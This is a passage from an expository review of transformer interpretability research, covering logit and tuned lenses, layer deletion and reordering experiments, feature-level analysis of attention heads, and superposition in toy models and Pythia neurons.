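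The successes also depended on the choice of task. Wang and colleagues say they chose theirs partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". They used only single-token names and sentences built from a few templates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task in the same model for similar reasons, because it is easy to score, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare results with. Repeated sequences and repeated names both let a model answer by copying a word from the prompt, which is what attention heads are built to do. Continuing most sentences also requires information the model has memorised, so success on these tasks probably overstates how much of a model's ordinary behaviour researchers could explain in the same way.

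Recall of athletes' sports may have been hard to explain because it depends on MLP layers, which may be hard to read, or because memorised facts follow no rule. Comparing it with the two-name task can't settle which, because that task differs in both respects, having a simple rule and depending mainly on attention. Modular addition helps to separate the two explanations, because it has a rule and the network uses its MLP layer to apply it. Nanda and colleagues could explain that network in detail, which suggests that the lack of a rule was a large part of the problem with the athletes. But their network had one layer and learned a single task, so its neurons did not also have to serve everything else that a language model learns.

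## Tests of layers and heads as units

The transformer's equations divide the network into layers and heads, and researchers who trace circuits usually take these as their units. But training may have divided the computation differently, since the equations allow one step to be spread over ten layers or one head to perform three unrelated tasks.

### Reading a prediction between layers

GPT-2 turns the last vector in the residual stream into scores for the next token by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied this final step to vectors from the middle of the network and found that the results often made sense. nostalgebraist named the technique the logit lens. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, then

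$$\text{final scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}u_k\Big),\qquad \text{logit lens}=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The lens leaves out everything the later layers would add. When the 48-layer version of GPT-2 was given part of a research abstract, its early prediction after "model with 175" was "million", and its final prediction was a comma (the correct word was "billion"). After "an aut", its prediction was first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final top prediction usually already ranked near the top.

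The residual sum makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist points out, a different network could compute exactly what GPT-2 does but rotate the vector at every layer, and the lens would show nonsense. The design still favours using the same coordinates across layers, for two reasons. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector as it was, so the coordinates stay the same unless a layer changes them. Weight decay also penalises the sum of the squared weights, so many small changes incur a smaller penalty than one large one. If the size of a change is proportional to the weights behind it, ten changes of size 0.1 incur a total penalty of $10\times0.1^2=0.1$, while a single change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1.

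On this reasoning, nostalgebraist expected early layers to resemble the input token and later ones to shift gradually towards the prediction. Instead, after the first layer the vector already looked more like the final output than like the input, a sudden jump that nobody had predicted from the equations. Some trace of the input remained, since in a direct comparison the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands among some 50,000 vocabulary entries.

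### A correction for every layer

The logit lens fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. Even where the lens appears to work, it can be badly biased towards certain words. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared them with the model's own average predictions. The KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times as large as the other.

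They identified two causes. The first is that the updates $u_k$ do not average out to zero, so leaving them out gives the unembedding step a kind of vector it never received in training. Adding a constant vector corrects for this. The second cause is that the coordinates drift. The further apart two layers are, the less similar the patterns of variation in their activations, and a few coordinates with enormous variance appear in some layers but not others. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and vector for each layer:

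$$\text{tuned lens} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues fitted $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reproduce the model's final predictions rather than the actual next word, so that training would not reward the lens for learning patterns in the text that the model had not learned. The lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. They also removed the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output, and these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output as well.

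The logit lens works on GPT-2 but not on BLOOM, and the residual sum can't explain the difference because both models add every layer's output to a shared stream. The design guarantees that vectors from different layers have the same number of dimensions and that the model will add later updates to them, but not that a direction means the same thing in layer 5 as in layer 40. Researchers have to use the model's activations to estimate how the meaning changes. The change is usually gradual. In Pythia 12B, a correction fitted to one layer worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. Corrections fitted to the base model LLaMA also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

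Because researchers fit the tuned lens to final predictions, it may show where the model will end up, not what it is computing at that layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports this criticism: when a problem has an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip it and show the final answer. The critics proposed the Jacobian lens instead, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It uses the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ on the final stream. At a single token position, the residual sum splits this matrix into two parts:

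$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}= I+\frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}u_k .$$

The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix $I$, which represents the direct path along the stream. It omits the second part, which covers how later layers respond to the change and depends on the prompt. The Jacobian lens therefore averages over many prompts and positions. Barez and colleagues note that its range is also limited. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model. Readings from earlier layers were noisy, and those from later layers only repeated the output.

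### Removing and reordering layers

Suppose two consecutive layers add $f$ and $g$ to the stream. In the normal order, the result is $x+f(x)+g(x+f(x))$. To a first approximation, where $f'$ and $g'$ are matrices of derivatives, this equals

$$x+f(x)+g(x)+g'(x)f(x).$$

Swapping the layers changes only the last term, which becomes $f'(x)g(x)$. Deleting the first layer removes both the last term and $f(x)$. So if each update is small, swapping the layers should harm a transformer less than deleting one. A stack of layers without a residual stream computes $g(f(x))$, and its equations give no reason to expect the swapped version, $f(g(x))$, to compute anything useful.

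Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the most likely next token. In the middle of the network, swaps did less damage than deletions, as the approximation suggests. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and in some models swapping the last two layers was too. The same equations describe the first layer and the tenth, so this difference came from training and from the first layer's position next to the embeddings. Lad and colleagues think the first layer effectively extends the embedding.

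Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages. The early layers join tokens into words and names, the next layers build features of the context, those after the midpoint turn these features into candidate predictions, and the last layers suppress the unlikely ones. Several measurements fit this account. Attention concentrates on nearby tokens in early layers. A simple classifier trained on the residual stream is best at distinguishing a river "bank" from a financial one when it uses activations from middle layers, although next-word predictions read from those layers with the logit lens are still very uncertain. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through. Each stage covers many layers. The stages don't appear in the transformer's equations, and the researchers had to locate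 them in trained models.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to trained models, mainly Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom may add a few strokes to the canvas before passing it on. They left the first and last few layers alone and rearranged the ones in between:

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on benchmark scores |
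|---|---|
| Skip them | gradual decline |
| Reverse their order | gradual decline, milder than skipping |
| Put them in random order | milder than reversing |
| Run them side by side and average the results | milder than skipping, worse than reversing |
| Run them side by side, three times over | mildest of all |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | worst, with scores soon at chance |

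The last row shows that the middle layers are not interchangeable. Although they can process each other's output, replacing a dozen of them with copies of one layer did more harm than leaving them out. Order also mattered more for some tasks than for others. When the layers ran side by side, scores fell steeply on school maths problems but much less on common-sense sentence completion. Sun and colleagues suggest that the maths problems require steps in a certain order within a single pass through the network.

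Whether two layers appear redundant can depend on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares replacing one layer with a copy of another and exchanging the two. An exchange keeps both layers' computations, so it was never more disruptive than a replacement in his tests. In the Pythia models he followed, the gap between the two measures grew from the start of training to the end, so it reflects something the layers learned. The choice of test can also matter when engineers want to shrink a model. When Garcia removed one layer from Qwen3-8B, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose by 9.6 per cent if he chose the layer by how similar the layers' activations were, and by 2.5 per cent if he chose it by the exchange test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the exchange and replacement tests led to equally good choices, so neither is a reliable guide for every transformer.

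### Depth without many steps

The transformer's equations show that a later layer can use an earlier one's results, but not the reverse. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that problems with more steps use more layers or that later steps happen later in the network, as researchers might expect from the equations. They skipped one layer at a time, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems, and measured how much every later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and hardly any on the model's computations at later tokens, though it still affected the current prediction. The second half thus appears to consist largely of independent adjustments to the next-token probabilities.

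The network did not use more of its depth for harder maths problems or for questions that required chaining more facts together. In arithmetic examples, the numbers needed for later steps did not stay important into later layers. Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and those of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly finds that the share of layers that build new combinations of features stays about the same as models grow.

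The design does predict part of this. At the start of training, normalisation gives each layer's output roughly the same expected size, while the stream grows with every addition. If $n$ additions of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is about $\sqrt n$ times as long as one of them, so a single addition would be about 16 per cent of the stream's length after 40 layers and 11 per cent after 80. Weight decay discourages later layers from compensating with larger weights. Csordás and colleagues did find smaller contributions late in the network, but in Llama 3.1 70B contributions stayed fairly steady through the first half and dropped sharply near the middle. At about the same point, layers switched from mostly erasing what was in the stream to mostly reinforcing it, which the growing stream alone would not produce.

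More recent work suggests that some groups of middle layers can usefully run twice. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B became more accurate on a set of exam questions when the block of layers 18 to 22 ran twice in a row, without retraining. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports gains on simple reasoning tasks from repeating a block of four middle layers. These results are compatible with Sun and colleagues' failure with copies of a single layer, because every original layer still ran. If a block can work on its own output, it may be a more natural unit than any one of its layers. But researchers found these blocks by trying many on a trained model, and the transformer's equations would allow any other grouping.

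### Where a head attends, in terms of features

Attention heads are smaller than layers, and researchers can say more about them from the equations. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, return to the QK formula but use features where the 2021 analysis of small transformers used tokens. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If feature $f$ has direction $v_f$ and strength $a_f(i)$ at position $i$, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is, apart from scaling, bias terms and reconstruction error,

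$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j \approx \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g .$$

A head's attention score can be expanded into a sum of terms, each pairing a feature at the current position with one at the position the head might attend to. Researchers can sort the terms by size to find the main reasons for the score. The expansion follows from the design, since the score is linear in each of the two positions' vectors, but the dictionary of features and its labels come from the trained model.

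Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is the task of an induction head. Kamath and colleagues found heads that moved information about "Aunt" to the word "Sally", and later heads that attended back to "Sally" and copied it. The later heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model gave a generic aunt's name instead. This required intervening on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads compensated, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. When the researchers held the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

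The same analysis can explain heads that match something other than words. In a poem, one head in the model Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so copying a repeated word can't explain this. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, which introduces a tool for viewing attention heads, traced the attention score to a match between two features, one for the vowel sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after the same sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break just as an ordinary induction head copies a word. Other heads match across languages, pair antonyms, or pair the first item of one list with the first item of another. Once researchers have features to put into the formula, they can still recognise an induction head in a large model as the mechanism from the two-layer transformers.

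Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues also found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in the input to the heads turned the answer from yes to no. The same heads also helped the model check whether $18+5=23$. A single head can therefore have a general role that is easy to state, although nobody has yet established how many kinds of statement these heads check.

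Explaining a score does not by itself explain where the head attends, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot automatically find the important reasons why a head did not attend to other tokens. Luger and colleagues add that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher, and that studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal this.

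Many heads attend mostly to the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink, because softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head that attends there adds almost nothing to the stream. In a text of 1,000 tokens where the other 999 have a score of 0, the first token needs a score of about 9.1 to receive 90 per cent of the attention. Kaul and colleagues added an extra 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets a head attend very little to any token. If all 1,000 scores are −10, the weights then add up to only about 4 per cent. Someone who knows the softmax formula therefore has good reason not to take heavy attention to the first token as a sign that the head uses its content.

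### Single heads on ordinary text

A head's behaviour on one chosen task may not show how it behaves in general. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role in the prompt under study, but warn that they expect the heads to do other things too. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis partly to check such labels. It shows which tokens a head attends to across many varied texts, and breaks down individual attention scores into features. They used it on several heads in Haiku, two of which were already known from narrower studies.

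One of these heads, in an early layer, attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to measure the width of a line. On ordinary text, it also has two unrelated behaviours. The tokeniser splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same for long words that the tokeniser splits, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours account for most of what the researchers saw the head do. They also formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation. So the original description was correct but covered only one of the three behaviours. The description of how the head treats years was also slightly wrong. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence,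 the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had not found that limit from the attention patterns or the features.

This head is polysemantic, which can happen without superposition. A neuron in an MLP layer writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write along many directions, up to 64 in GPT-2 small, and can use some for years and others for line breaks. Later components could then tell from the head's output alone which job it is doing. Luger and colleagues drew this conclusion from the sizes of the matrices, but they could not say whether their head keeps its jobs separate in this way or uses superposition.

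The second head selects answers. Kamath and colleagues had found that, on multiple-choice questions, heads attended to a "correct answer" feature at the right option and helped the model name it. None of the ordinary texts that activated this head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also attended to relevant material in dialogues and when the model was classifying the sentiment of a text. Its OV circuit always copied the content the head attended to. Its QK circuit matched a feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a feature for being about to produce such content, but the features differed between settings. The features for relevant content were nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together.

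Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general job, which is to find the content that the model is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The narrow study described one instance of this job as if it were the whole job, rather than missing separate jobs.

A third head, in the middle of the network, picks out cities that are not in a given country, although it seemed at first to link places and people. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim they are all in one country, although one of them is not. In 98 per cent of cases, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The weights account for this. In the residual stream, a country's vector is slightly similar to those of its own cities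 (an average cosine of 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The head's query and key matrices reverse this, giving an average cosine of −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign ones, so the country's own cities get lower attention scores.

On ordinary text, this rule explained much less. Some of the passages that activated the head had nothing to do with places, and others named several places in the same region with no odd one out. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", which seemed meaningless. The features showed that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so these countries usually produced more attention to "a"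 than Zambia did, but much less than Ivory Coast. The rule worked almost perfectly on a template but captured only part of the head's behaviour. Researchers could easily have mistaken it for a full explanation, particularly since the weights agreed with it.

### Features spread over several heads

A head may also be too small a unit. In attention superposition, several heads together carry a feature that no one of them carries alone. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for this in an 18-layer transformer. They trained multi-token transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an attention layer, sometimes together with its MLP. For each feature, the transcoder computes a strength $z_f(s)$ at every source position $s$, carries it to other positions, and writes it there along a direction $d_f$. To carry it, the transcoder uses the original heads' attention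 weights $A^h_{ts}$, in a mixture that it learns separately for each feature:

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_f d_f\sum_{s\le t}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\,A^{h}_{ts}\Big)\,z_f(s).$$

The numbers $\lambda_{f,h}$ show which heads a feature uses. Many of the 100,000 features had clear patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads that researchers had already identified as induction heads, so the learned features largely match the design's units for that behaviour.

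Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked unrelated tokens. The researchers treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Some loss was expected, because the single-head version is a special case of the first version and can't outperform it if both train well, so the size of the gap and the drop in interpretability are more informative than the fact that there was a gap.

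Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether attention features span more than one layer. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and a separate one on each layer. At the same error, the joint dictionary needed about half as many active features as the separate dictionaries combined. They take this as significant evidence that attention features span layers. However, heads in both layers read from a residual stream that changes gradually, so the same information may appear in both sets of values, and a joint dictionary needs to record it only once. They also chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, which makes some duplication likely. They asked readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

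A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some attention features are spread over several heads, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. To confirm one, they would want a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but is clear from a few heads together. The heads that jointly measure line width don't count, because each can be understood by itself. The transcoder experiments show that mixtures of heads describe attention more compactly than single heads do, but not that the model itself computes with them.

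It is also unclear what should replace the head as a unit. For MLP layers, researchers can train a transcoder with the same structure as the original, in which each unit reads one direction and writes one direction. A copying head, however, transfers many kinds of information under one rule. The multi-token transcoder splits that rule into many features because it also gives each feature a single output direction. Jermyn and colleagues grouped features that used similar mixtures of heads to see whether the groups fell into a few natural sizes, such as single associations and large copying operations. They found a continuous range of sizes instead.

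Their transcoders also take the attention patterns from the original heads, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did. When the researchers tried to rebuild those patterns from pairs of single directions, they could not do it well with a reasonably small number of pairs, and about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) allows each component to have a few dimensions instead of one. It reports interpretable components in large language models that represent categories of meaning and which items in a text belong together. These components still lie within the query and key spaces of individual heads, so even methods that look for finer units start from the design's division into heads.

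## Superposition in toy models and tiny transformers

To build a toy model, researchers invent the features, generate data from them and train a small network on the result. They therefore know everything there was to learn, as well as the architecture and the loss, whereas they don't know which features a trained language model has learned. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used such networks to show that superposition occurs, which earlier researchers had only hypothesised. Even with this knowledge, they were surprised by how the trained networks arranged their features.

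### A network with too little room

In the main model of Elhage and colleagues, an input is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number $x_i$ gives the strength of one feature. It is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

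ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the compressed vector $h$, and the network reads the feature back by measuring how far $h$ points in that direction. The learned offset $b$ can be negative, which removes small false readings. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ makes errors on some features cost more than errors on others. The set-up is far simpler than a transformer, but a neuron in an MLP layer reads the residual stream in much the same way.

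The researchers gave one network 20 features and five dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network learned the five most important features and ignored the other 15, however rarely the features were active. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. When the features were active less often, the network began to store more than five by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important features.

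### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two dimensions to represent three equally important features, each independently equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It could give two features a dimension each and always output 0 for the third. The squared error is then 1 whenever the third feature is present, so the expected error is $p$.

Alternatively, the network could point the three directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so when only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, and the output is exactly right. Errors occur only when features coincide:

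| Features present | Probability | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1-p)^3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | $3p(1-p)^2$ | 1 for that feature, 0 for the others | 0 |
| Two | $3p^2(1-p)$ | ½ for each of the two, 0 for the other | ½ |
| All three | $p^3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The expected error is therefore

$$\tfrac12\cdot 3p^2(1-p)+3p^3=1.5p^2+1.5p^3.$$

If each feature is present with probability $p = 0.05$, the triangle's error is 0.0039, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. The triangle has the lower error whenever $p$ is below about 0.46.

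The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the false readings of −½ remain even when only one feature is present, and the expected error is $1.5p+1.5p^2$, which at every value of $p$ is worse than dropping a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that the triangle's three directions add up to zero. The network therefore stores the same vector when all three features are equally strong as when none is present, and no readout could tell these cases apart.

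In a third option, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the third feature has its own dimension. The error is 2 when both paired features are present, so the expected error is $2p^2$. When $p$ is 5 per cent, this is 0.005, slightly worse than the triangle, but above $p=1/3$ the pair does better. The comparison also changes if the network uses a bias to output the average value $p$ for a dropped feature instead of 0. The expected error from dropping a feature is then $p(1-p)$, and all three arrangements have the same expected error at $p=1/3$.

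### Sudden changes and regular shapes

With more features, the loss can still be split by how many are present at once. If there are 20 features, each present 5 per cent of the time, two or more occur together in 26 per cent of inputs. At 1 per cent, the figure is only 1.7 per cent, and nearly all the loss comes from inputs with one feature. The ReLU completely removes negative interference for these inputs, so sharing adds little loss.

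Importance matters because sharing harms both features. Suppose two binary features compete for one dimension, and the second is $I$ times as important as the first. Dropping the second costs $Ip$, dropping the first costs $p$, and storing them in opposite directions costs $(1+I)p^2$. Sharing is best when

$$p<\frac{I}{1+I}\quad\text{and}\quad p<\frac{1}{1+I}.$$

Two equally important features should share a dimension whenever each is present less than half the time. If one is ten times as important as the other, they should share only when $p$, the probability that each is present, is below about 0.09. Above that, they occur together often enough to interfere too much with the more important feature.

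Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a similar two-feature problem, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. They found sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension, and giving it its own dimension, which they call a phase change. The loss of the best arrangement changes continuously with sparsity, but where two loss curves cross, its slope changes abruptly and the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. A small change in the data can therefore produce a very different network with the same design.

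*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) found broadly similar regions in a different toy model, whose output is a quadratic function. The most important features each get a full dimension, and the least important get none. Shi and colleagues explain that an intermediate group can share dimensions if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. For example, a feature that is 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of about 18.

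The arrangements become more elaborate in larger toy models. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the triangle, each feature scores $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$, and the three scores add up to the two dimensions available. The networks' features clustered at a few such fractions: ¾ for the corners of a tetrahedron, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for opposite pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere would spread out. If we fix how many features the network stores and assume that only one is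 present at a time, minimising the loss becomes a version of that problem.

The researchers suspected that these shapes were partly peculiar to their model, and the quadratic model tends to put many features into one large overlapping block instead. Correlations between features also change the arrangement. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room, or side by side if there is less. With even less room, the network merges two of them into one direction that represents their sum. Features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions. To predict any of this for a language model, researchers would need to know how often each feature occurs and which features occur together, and they can't read either from the transformer's equations.

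The main toy model has no hidden neurons, so its directions can rotate freely. Elhage and colleagues added neurons by also applying a ReLU to the compressed vector, which gives it a privileged basis. With 10 features and five neurons, most neurons represented a single feature when features were common, and more became polysemantic as features became rarer. In the sparsest setting that *Toy Models of Superposition* describes, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each level of sparsity, because single runs often ended with a higher loss. Someone who worked out the best arrangement in advance could therefore be wrong about a particular trained network.

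### How many directions fit

At most $m$ directions in an $m$-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but many more fit if a little overlap is acceptable. Suppose we pick $N$ directions at random. The probability that the cosine between any two of them is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than $N^2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. If this is no more than 1, some choice of directions must have no such pairs. At least

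$$N=e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions therefore fit, a number that grows exponentially with the width of the space.

In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, this bound guarantees about 2,200 directions with cosines of up to 0.2 between them, and about 32 million with cosines of up to 0.3. For cosines of up to 0.1, it guarantees only seven, which is useless because 768 directions fit at right angles. In 10,000 dimensions, it guarantees more than 70 billion directions with cosines of up to 0.1.

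These counts compare directions two at a time, but in a network all the features present interfere at once. If $k$ other features each have strength 1 and point in random directions, together they typically cause a false reading of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. In 768 dimensions, 50 such features cause a false reading of about 0.26, and 500 cause one of about 0.81, nearly as large as a real feature. Capacity therefore depends much more on how many features occur together than on how many exist.

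Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues that the required width grows almost as $k^2$ if a single linear map must read every feature accurately for any combination of up to $k$ active features. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector needs a width roughly proportional to $k$. The quadratic limit probably matters more for a transformer because heads and neurons first read the stream with a linear map, although later non-linear steps can remove some of the interference.

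### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

The number of directions makes superposition possible, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network stores two features along two neurons' axes and we rotate the directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions and by whether a decoder can still recover the features, not by what neurons respond to. Superposition can also occur in a space without neurons, such as the residual stream.

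*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows that neurons can become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Its toy model is similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, but training also penalises the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature makes larger weights grow faster. As a result, the neuron that happens to respond most to a feature at the start usually ends up as the only one representing it.

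If the same neuron starts out ahead for two features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, it may win both. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any given pair has a probability of $1/m$ of colliding in this way. In about half the collisions, the two weights have opposite signs, so dogs push the neuron up and aeroplanes push it down. The final ReLU removes the negative readings, and nothing in the loss separates the two features. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so we should expect about

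$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 neurons and still 4 with 4,096 neurons. The experiments closely matched this formula.

The result may depend on the training data, in which each input contained only one feature. A dog and an aeroplane in the same input would push the neuron in opposite directions and cancel, so if they appeared together often enough, separating them would lower the loss. Lecomte and colleagues still consider their assumption fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together.

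Other toy models also suggest that adding neurons isn't enough to give every neuron a single meaning. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), the number of neurons with a single meaning rose as the networks grew, but their share peaked at one neuron per feature. The fall in larger networks may be partly due to too little training. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that common measurements in language models confuse superposition with words that have several senses. For example, a neuron that responds to both a river bank and a savings bank may only be detecting the word "bank".

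### Single neurons and groups of neurons in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called sparse probes, to predict a property of the text from the activations of at most $k$ neurons in an MLP layer. If a probe works with one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the property, but if it needs several, the property may be spread across them. The researchers tested more than 100 properties, such as the language of a passage or the grammatical role of a word.

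One group of probes looked for 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons in early layers responded to a term and ignored other phrases that contained only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons for "social security" each had this problem, but they rarely responded to the same unrelated phrases, so the sum of their activations separated the term almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. They believed this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

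Two-word phrases suit superposition because only one can end at a given token, so their features are never active together. An idealised case suggests that neurons detecting these phrases would need large input weights and large negative offsets. Suppose a model arranges phrases around a circle at 10-degree intervals, and a neuron must output 1 for one phrase and 0 for its neighbours. The neighbours' directions have a cosine of 0.985 with that phrase's direction, so the neuron must magnify a difference of 0.015 to 1. This requires an input weight of about 66 and an offset of about −65. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar argument to predict this pattern for neurons in superposition, and found it mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers.

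In the middle layers, by contrast, they found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning. One responded to French text and another to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss by 8 per cent on French text and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, removing such a neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. Models may dedicate neurons to features of a whole passage because these features matter at many tokens and often occur alongside other features, which would make interference harmful.

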